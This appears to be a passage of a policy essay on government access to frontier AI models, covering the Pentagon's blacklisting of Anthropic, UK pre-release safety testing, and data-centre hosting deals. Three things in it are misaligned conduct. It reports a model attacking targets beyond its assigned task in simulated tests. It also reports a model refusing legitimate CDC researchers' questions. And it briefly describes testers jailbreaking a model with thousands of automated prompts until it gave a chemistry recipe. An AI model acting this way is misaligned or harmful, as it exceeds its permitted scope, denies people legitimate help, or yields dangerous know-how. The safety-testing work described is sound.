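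Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

### Two designations and two rulings

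Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It won one and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The Pentagon had also abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the model was running on a military system. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, but she objected to the additional penalties it had imposed on Anthropic.

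The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

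Both rulings can stand because the judges read the two laws as setting different tests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a hostile motive, which neither court found in Anthropic. The majority in Washington held that the law in its case requires only a reasonable fear that the product could fail the government. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required a hostile motive.

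The evidence for that fear was thin. The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Judge Lin's order, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also cited Anthropic's control over training and updates. But every AI supplier trains its own models and most update them, so the same reasoning would probably let the Pentagon designate any AI company it was in a dispute with.

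Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

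At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work, but the wider federal ban was not in force. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government. Participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used an earlier Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm said would once have taken a larger team several months. While the designation stands, the Pentagon's own security teams presumably cannot use Mythos 5.2.

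### How long it took to replace Claude

Hegseth allowed six months for the phase-out, until late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, had moved months earlier.

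The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said that the department had been using Claude only a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that models are hard to remove once they are built into other systems. The technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but Palantir is a military contractor and had little room to say otherwise.

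The whole replacement took 220 days. At the four-month doubling rate, task length would grow about 3.5-fold in that time. The Pentagon could tolerate the delay because Claude kept running in the meantime, and Amodei had offered several times to help with a handover. If the supplier had cut off service at once, by choice or under a court order, the gap would have been much larger.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now has agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. According to the BBC, Google, xAI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed contracts with the Pentagon during the dispute. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had a strong motive to say this, but his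 account at least suggests that the replacements are usable.

A contract for a good model does not guarantee that staff can use it well. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect the models to an inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In a takeoff, a department with such restrictions could have the best models under contract and still fall behind the companies that make them.

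It is unclear how OpenAI's new Pentagon contracts fit Hegseth's January order. OpenAI stated in July that the contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits look at least as strict as the ones Anthropic was blacklisted for defending. The contracts may be consistent with the order if their wording forbids only what the Pentagon already considers unlawful, or lets the Pentagon decide what counts as a breach.

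### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), which reported the threat, this Cold War law lets the president compel companies to accept particular contracts and give them priority.

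Rozenshtein, writing before the deadline, argued that the law's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. The easiest demand to defend would be that a company serve the military before its other customers if chips were scarce, which is close to what the law was written for. Such an order could be especially valuable in a takeoff.

An order to supply Claude without the limits on use would be more legally doubtful. Removing the limits would require no engineering, because they were only contract terms, but the government would be demanding terms that Anthropic had never offered anyone. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks would go further. Anthropic could argue that the government was asking for a different product, and perhaps that it was dictating what the company's model may say. No court has decided these questions for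 a frontier model.

The threat also conflicted with the designation. Judge Lin pointed out that the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. Congress has to renew the act periodically, so a president who used it this way might soon lose it.

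Even a successful order might get the government less than it wanted. The government could obtain the current model but would still depend on Anthropic's engineers for repairs, advice and the next version. A company under compulsion can choose to do no more than the order requires.

### Requests from the White House

Officials can also influence access without a formal order, as the White House tried to do with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. In July the press reported that the White House was deciding who received new models, which the White House denied.

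Both accounts could be roughly true. A company that has just seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's best products may treat a request as an order, even if the officials who made it think the company is free to refuse. Kessler, the export-control chief, probably encouraged companies to see requests that way with his remark to Congress about his bureau's tools.

A telephone request is the quickest way for the government to influence a release, and the hardest to challenge. Anthropic could sue over the supply-chain designation because Hegseth had signed a formal determination, which he then had to defend in court. A company that agrees to a request by telephone has no formal decision to challenge, and customers who lose access as a result may never learn why.

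### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Durability | Control over use | Likely effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Fast once an agreement exists, but the company decides what to show | Depends on goodwill and the current administration | None beyond the tests | Good, if officials keep secrets and treat rivals equally |
| Procurement | Slow for a new supplier; Anthropic's security vetting took 18 months | Lasts for the contract, unless the parties fall out | Whatever the contract allows | Good, unless the buyer punishes a refusal |
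| Defense Production Act | Fast to order, slower if the company sues | Untested for frontier models | Possibly wide; unclear for limits on use and retraining | Poor; the company has reason to do the minimum |
| White House requests | Days or less | Lasts while companies fear the alternative | Over who gets a model more than what they do with it | Quick compliance, perhaps less openness later |

Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic in court, as did OpenAI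 and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

However, companies have so far kept signing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs with CAISI two months after the designation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models after the June order, so pressure seems to have worked at least once. But a signed agreement is a poor measure of how open a company is. In a takeoff, officials would most want early notice of a powerful model that exists only inside a company, and a company that feared punishment could withhold that information without breaking any contract.

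### Who should decide what a model is used for

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful operation, but nobody elected the executives of an AI company. The Pentagon argued that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose. If each supplier added its own exceptions, commanders would have to remember which model was allowed for which task, and a contract dispute could arise during an operation. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

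Anthropic's case rests partly on what it knows about Claude, which Amodei told Michael was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also objected to mass surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection. Another argument rests on freedom of contract, since a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

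The government clearly has the stronger argument about choosing its suppliers, and even Judge Lin agreed with it on that point. Its case for punishing Anthropic is much weaker, because the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from other companies without barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

The two limits on use should also be treated differently. Whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon is largely a technical question, and government evaluators could test it without relying on either side's claims. Congress should decide how far the state may watch its citizens. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

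All of this is easier to settle while several companies are close to the frontier. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's terms because he had other vendors. If one company pulled several months ahead during a takeoff, the Pentagon's only alternatives would be much weaker models. The company's refusal would then be the veto that Hegseth objected to, and the government would be far more tempted to use the Defense Production Act than it was in February.

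## Britain's access to unreleased models, withheld and restored

For several years the British government has tested leading American models before their public release. In September 2026 it did not get to test at least one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The press then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. By 12 October a British minister had announced that access was secure again.

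### Voluntary from the start

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first AI safety summit, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff study what the strongest models can do and how easily someone could misuse them. The government committed £240 million to the institute in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

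Britain at first tested unreleased models with the United States. In November 2024 its AI Security Institute announced a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had carried out with the American institute that later became CAISI. In the summer of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the journalist Paul Sandle that the British institute had early access to almost every frontier model.

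Developers give this access voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that an earlier plan for an AI bill would have changed the institute's legal status, but in his interview with Sandle, Narayan said only that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem useful. The institute has agreements with the developers, but when Anthropic withheld a model, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, stressed his staff's daily contact with the company and did not claim a breach. The agreements therefore seem to establish a way of working without giving Britain a right to any particular model. Whether and how early Britain gets a model depends on the goodwill of the company and, since 2026, of the US government.

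### What the testers receive

Ministers usually say only that access comes before deployment, which could mean two months or two days. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies may speak more freely to testers who keep quiet, but the silence also makes it hard for Parliament to notice when access shrinks, and the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times.

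More is known about the depth of access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off, and it also attacks models with their safeguards on. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes staff using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous chemistry question, until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers tell the company about the problems they find. A company can allow all this testing and still keep the weights on its servers.

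The institute's right to test models did not protect British customers' access to them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. By then, the Commerce Department's order had cut off British customers' access to Fable 5.

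### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In a milder letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

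On 24 September Politico reported the White House request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The same office had asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official as saying that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, but the British government's public statement mentioned only close cooperation with the United States (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

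Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, and cited Mythos 5.1 as evidence. That may be right, but nobody has published the date of the request. If officials made it after 1 September, something else must have kept the model from Britain. One possibility is the White House's reported control over who receives restricted models, which The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described in July. Anthropic's launch announcement fits this explanation, because the company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add domestic and international partners.

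There is less evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. ITPro reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, but it based this on Politico's account of the request, not on a refusal by either company. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

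### Where the Astra test fits

On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, The Next Web published *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). It reported the institute's finding that a pre-release version of Astra had attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked to in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

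OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and de Zoete told Byrne in his letter that month that the institute had tested it before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as citing Astra to show that Britain still saw models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Because the testing took place weeks before the 28 September report, the report doesn't show whether OpenAI ignored the White House by sharing anything after its request.

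Britain's access to the two models differed, although they were released only two days apart. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with Astra, or OpenAI shared it before any request arrived. Washington also wanted to approve every user of Mythos 5.1, a restricted product with relaxed safeguards, which may also explain the difference. Whatever the reason, Britain had no agreement that guaranteed it access to both models.

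### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. According to Butcher's summary of that report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented, according to a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

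Narayan gave the official British confirmation in a speech the next day. He said the government had worked with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, without acknowledging any loss of access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as confirming that the institute was testing the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon". That was the only model he named, and it belongs to Google, which the September reports had not listed among the companies that received the request. His speech was good evidence that the institute was testing new models, but it did not establish that Anthropic or OpenAI had handed over another unreleased one.

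### Expertise or diplomacy

The press mostly credited diplomacy. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Ministers benefit from this explanation, but the timing supports it. The institute was just as skilled in September, when it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, as it was in October, so its expertise alone can't explain why the White House changed its mind.

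Still, lobbying would probably have achieved less without the AI Security Institute. The institute offers companies specialist testing at public expense, by people who have government knowledge of security threats and no product to sell. A developer that learns from the institute about Astra's unrequested attacks can work on the problem before it harms a customer. Washington benefits too, because the institute's tasks include informing allied governments. Narayan could therefore offer something in return for access instead of asking for a favour, as an ally without such a body would have had to do.

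American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The September request was for a delay, and American agencies may have finished their reviews. Published documents don't show how much each of these causes contributed to restoring access. Most likely, the institute gave British ministers a good argument, which they made to an administration already becoming more willing to cooperate on safety.

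Technical expertise gives Britain only limited leverage. CAISI and private American testers do similar work, so a company can manage for a few weeks without British help. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind but got no exception in September, when it had the same access to Mythos 5.1 as a country with no institute. The expertise also depends on access, because staff who cannot study new models gradually lose the knowledge that made companies want to work with them.

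Washington can also use Britain's dependence as leverage. Britain plans to make common AI standards the focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, while Trump has called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". If the White House can suspend the institute's access by asking two companies, British ministers have a reason to be careful about how hard they push for those standards. There is no public evidence that Washington has threatened to suspend access for this reason. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

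### Weeks before release or weeks after

A simple example shows why a delay matters. Suppose testers need 14 days to find a serious weakness in a model's safeguards, the company needs another seven to fix it, and the company will not move its release date. These numbers are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

| When British testing starts | Testers find the flaw | Company fixes it | Days the public model has the flaw |
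|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days before release | 14 days before release | 7 days before release | 0 |
| 7 days before release, after a 21-day US review | 7 days after release | 14 days after release | 14 |
| On the day of release | 14 days after release | 21 days after release | 21 |

In the middle row, Britain still has pre-release access, but the public is exposed to the flaw for two-thirds as long as it would be with no early access. The number of days Britain gets therefore matters as much as the promise of access. An American review with no deadline could leave Britain no time to test a model before release. The loss would be smaller if American testers found the same flaw and had it fixed, or if Washington shared its results promptly.

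Without early access, a government also has less time to warn and protect its own people. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after the institute had worked with the company on the model. A week later, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), from the technology secretary and the security minister, told British business leaders about the threat. Defenders need that time for repairs. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and that officials were still trying to patch them faster. The White House wanted its own review first for the same reason. Its concern for American systems was legitimate, but British hospitals and banks face the same attackers and have less time to prepare if the United States goes first.

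Testing after release may be less thorough, because a tester who buys the commercial product gets it with the safeguards on. The company can still supply a version without them, but it has less reason to hurry once the product is earning money. Britain could not buy even the commercial version of Mythos 5.1, since no organisation outside the United States had it.

These delays matter more as companies release new models faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so the 21 days in the last row would be a quarter of that interval. An agreement that gives testers access "before release" would also miss any model that a company kept for its own research, unless the agreement covered internal use.

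### What would make the access firmer

Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit models for early testing before selling them in the country. This would help against a company that was merely reluctant. But a company under pressure from the White House would have to break British law, defy its own government or stay out of the British market, and many would choose to stay out. The law would also not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain.

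An agreement with Washington would address the problem more directly, because the companies cannot promise that their own government will not interfere. It could follow the example of the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If American and British teams test at the same time, neither has to wait for the other. The United States could reasonably ask for strict security at the institute, and in return Britain could ask for a minimum number of days of access and notice before any suspension. As with the standing licence for an allied health ministry, the two governments would need to agree on these terms before a crisis.

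## Hosting data centres in return for model access

Some middle powers have land and electricity that American AI companies want. In a compute-for-access deal, a country lets a company build or rent data centres on its territory, and in return the company guarantees the country access to its models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the idea in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded on 19 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for a week.

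### What each side wants

AI companies are short of chips for inference. Leicht estimates that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts) within one to two years could probably get a promise of access to models in return. The companies also have political reasons to build abroad. Local opposition has stopped data-centre projects in the United States, and a company with all its computing capacity in one country depends heavily on that country's government.

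There is good evidence of the shortage. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that both companies tried to rent a building in West Virginia that went to Anthropic. But hosting countries also compete with each other. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bidding for the computing work that Silicon Valley may move offshore. Each country can ask for less when companies have more places to build.

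Leicht wants countries to ask for access parity. If Fable 5 goes on sale in the United States, it should also go on sale in any country that has hosted a data centre for Anthropic. Customers there would still pay for it, so Anthropic should lose little by promising this, at least while it has enough chips to serve everyone.

Parity with the American market doesn't cover models that ordinary Americans cannot buy, such as Mythos 5. Leicht thinks hosting would help a country only slightly in getting access to those models, and that the country would also have to meet American security standards, including on its companies' ties to China. His interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June export order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials linked to China. The promise of parity also wouldn't cover a model that a company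 keeps for its own research.

### Contracts with companies instead of treaties

Leicht would rather governments sign hosting deals with AI companies than with Washington, because the US government can reopen a treaty whenever it wants another concession. For example, the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which included data centres, stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025.

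If Washington were considering a restriction, Anthropic and Nvidia would have their own reasons to protect contracts they had signed, and could ask for an exemption for the countries where they had invested. Forethought also sees a benefit for the companies, because data centres abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

These arguments have some force, but companies sometimes back out of deals. OpenAI withdrew from its part of the British plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Companies also differ in their influence in Washington. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to restore access to its models in June, yet Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Leicht accepts that a company on better terms with the administration would make a better advocate.

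### The price of a gigawatt

Two recent leases indicate what computing capacity costs. The Business Times' *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup* reports that Anthropic will pay Volta, a cloud company, $10 billion over six years for capacity at a 133-megawatt (MW) site in Norway, or about $12.5 million per MW a year. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* describes a six-year, $45 billion contract for 460 MW in West Virginia, or about $16.3 million per MW a year. In both cases, unnamed sources identified Anthropic as the customer.

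At those prices, 1 GW provides computing services worth $12.5 billion to $16.3 billion a year. The Norwegian figure may be too high because Volta may use other sites to fulfil part of the contract, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*.

Most of this value doesn't come from the hosting country. Volta rents the Norwegian site from Bitdeer, a Bitcoin-mining company, for an average of about $290 million a year, or $2.2 million per MW. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic reportedly pays Volta. Most of the rest presumably goes on Nvidia chips, financing and Volta's costs and profit.

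Electricity is a smaller part of the total. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) gives a price of 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour at Narvik, in northern Norway, and up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. A year's electricity would therefore cost roughly $0.4 billion at Narvik and up to $0.9 billion elsewhere in Europe. In total, the country and its businesses would supply a 1 GW site and its power, worth roughly $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year, and the tenant would pay for both.

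Cheap electricity gives a country little leverage. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper that models 85 countries, finds that the cost of producing computing services differs by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware is the largest cost and sells at world prices. Stable regulation, reliable power contracts and good relations with the buyer's country matter more. A middle power can mainly offer speed, by granting permits quickly and connecting data centres to the grid early.

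The value of access parity is harder to estimate, but a rough formula shows what it depends on:

value per year = yearly gain from frontier models × chance of exclusion in a year × length of exclusion in years × share of exclusions the promise prevents

The gain is the extra output compared with using the best substitute. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country has an economy of $3 trillion and, without a deal, a 10% chance each year of losing access for six months, and that a promise of parity would halve that chance.

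| Gain from frontier models over the best substitute | Gain per year | Value of the promise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | $3 billion | $75 million |
| 1% of output | $30 billion | $750 million |
| 10% of output | $300 billion | $7.5 billion |

In the first row, the promise is worth asking for but not worth a large subsidy. In the second, the country could give the tenant free electricity, valued at Narvik prices, and still gain overall. In the third, it could also provide the site for free. A takeoff would move a country down the table if the company kept selling its best models. If the promise prevented only a tenth of exclusions, every figure in the last column would fall by four-fifths.

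### What hosting countries have been promised

Leicht said in June that he knew of no deal that guaranteed access to frontier models, although he expected future deals to do so. The closest was Stargate Norway, a planned 230 MW site near Narvik that OpenAI announced in July 2025 with the data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* said that Aker and Nscale would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the computing capacity. Nscale added that it and Aker, as OpenAI customers, would have local access to OpenAI's models. These commitments fall well short of guaranteeing that Norwegians could buy any model available to Americans.

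OpenAI then failed to sign a contract for the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. According to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, OpenAI now plans to lease the capacity through Microsoft, which is cheaper. It can therefore use the data centre without a direct agreement with the companies that built it. A government that wants a lasting promise should attach it to the site's permit or grid connection, so that it binds every AI company whose models run there.

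Anthropic's reported lease at Tydal, also in Norway, is purely commercial. Anthropic buys from Volta, which rents from Bitdeer. Press accounts describe the rent, bank guarantees and construction dates, but mention no promise of model access for Norway. The government is not a party to either contract, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to get access. Tydal does show how quickly a country can offer capacity if a site already has power. Bitdeer developed the site for Bitcoin mining, and plans to deliver the first half of Volta's capacity by the end of December 2026 and the rest by the end of March. However, 1 GW would take seven or eight sites of that size.

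The Gulf has much larger projects. Jain (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 in $1bn deal to develop sovereign AI*, describes a planned 5 GW Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi that is expected to cost more than $30 billion. Leicht thinks the UAE could not also have demanded guaranteed access to models, because it was already difficult to persuade Washington to allow the chip imports. The UAE has instead gained the chance to sell computing services to other countries. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has agreed to help set up cloud capacity in Vietnam, where local partners have committed to buy up to $1 billion of services.

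Countries also ask for other things in return for hosting. When Trinidad and Tobago agreed to let American companies build data centres, the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* reports that critics asked whether the jobs would justify the electricity and water the centres would use. Britain has considered making data centres invest in their local communities (Collins 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). Such benefits may be necessary to win over residents, but each one a country asks for leaves it less room to bargain for model access.

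### If the deal breaks down

Suppose a country hosts 1 GW of Anthropic's inference capacity and has a written promise of parity, but the company stops serving customers there. The government can retaliate by cutting off the site's power. Either side can act within minutes, so the outcome depends on which can hold out longer.

Anthropic would lose capacity worth $34 million to $45 million a day at the prices above. The Energy Mag reports that the company has arranged up to 5 GW through Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's chips from 2027, so a further 1 GW would be roughly a tenth of the total. Much of that capacity doesn't exist yet, but the company could still send requests to other data centres, slow its service or postpone some research. The loss would matter more in a takeoff, when the company could use every chip to speed up its own work.

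The country would probably be worse off. If frontier models added 1% to its $3 trillion economy, losing them would cost it about $82 million a day, and hospitals or banks that depended on them could be in trouble within hours. Cutting the power would also hurt the company that owns the chips, which might have had no part in the decision to withdraw access, and would frighten off future investors. Threatening to cut the power is therefore more useful for discouraging a commercial breach than for getting a model back.

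The country's leverage also depends on whether the site is used for training or inference. AGSI argues that customers can move inference between data centres easily and choose largely on price, whereas training a frontier model ties them to a site for longer. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media says inference has to stay close to users because even short delays matter. Both can be right, because some tasks tolerate delay better than others. A chatbot needs to answer quickly, but someone who gives an AI agent a six-hour task won't notice an extra fraction of a second. As more inference shifts to long tasks, being near many users will give a country less of an advantage.

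The country's leverage also changes once the site is built. Before construction, the AI company needs land and power quickly, and the government can offer them to a rival. Afterwards, the government has power over the building's owner because the building cannot move, but the AI company only rents and can leave when its lease ends. A government could keep some of its leverage by approving a large site in stages. For example, it could divide the site into five stages of 200 MW and connect each new stage only if the company is keeping its promise of model access.

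There would also be little point in punishing the company if Washington had ordered the cut-off. A contract can assign the cost of an export order, and Mondaq's *Geopolitics, AI, And Data Center Development* calls contracts a key tool for dividing regulatory risk. But the company would still obey the order, as Anthropic did in June. Leicht himself argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic depends on American investors and computing capacity and won't leave them at a critical moment.

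Leicht called the June order a "red herring" for his proposal because Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from everyone, so British and American customers alike lost access. He also argued that officials with serious security fears would be unlikely to leave a model on open sale to every American company. The outcome fits his argument, but the order itself applied only to foreigners. If AI companies become able to check their users' nationality, a similar order could cut off everyone except Americans, which parity should prevent.

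Leicht is right that a treaty covering trade, food and technology would be fragile. But a contract alone leaves the hosting country exposed to a US order restricting model access, so the country should also seek a standing licence from Washington for named users. The hosting contract would give the AI company a reason to help obtain that licence.

Hosting also carries a military risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become more interested in data centres as a way to hurt their rivals. A country with a large American site could become a target in a conflict between the United States and China that it had no part in starting.

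### A weaker model in reserve

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that countries import frontier models but keep a less capable one as a fallback. He distinguishes three risks that require different protections.

The mildest risk is that a supplier raises prices or offers a worse product. A country should keep its software portable and avoid data-centre deals that commit it to a single developer.

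A more serious risk is that a supplier short of chips limits how much a country can use. Parity alone may not help, because a model can be on sale everywhere and still be too slow or too heavily rationed to be useful. A hosting agreement should therefore specify an amount of capacity as well as a right to buy. Reserving a tenth of a 1 GW site for local customers at American prices would give them priority access to $1.25 billion to $1.6 billion of computing services a year.

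The worst case is that a country loses all access to foreign models. Leicht doesn't think a country can afford to run its whole economy on its own models as a precaution. He suggests secure national data centres for the most sensitive government work, and a developer, at home or in a close ally, whose models stay reasonably near the frontier. Mistral, the French AI company, could be a shared fallback for Europe. He warns governments not to expect such models to catch up with the best soon, and not to force businesses to use them. He criticises France for making its civil servants use what he considers a poor substitute for Zoom.

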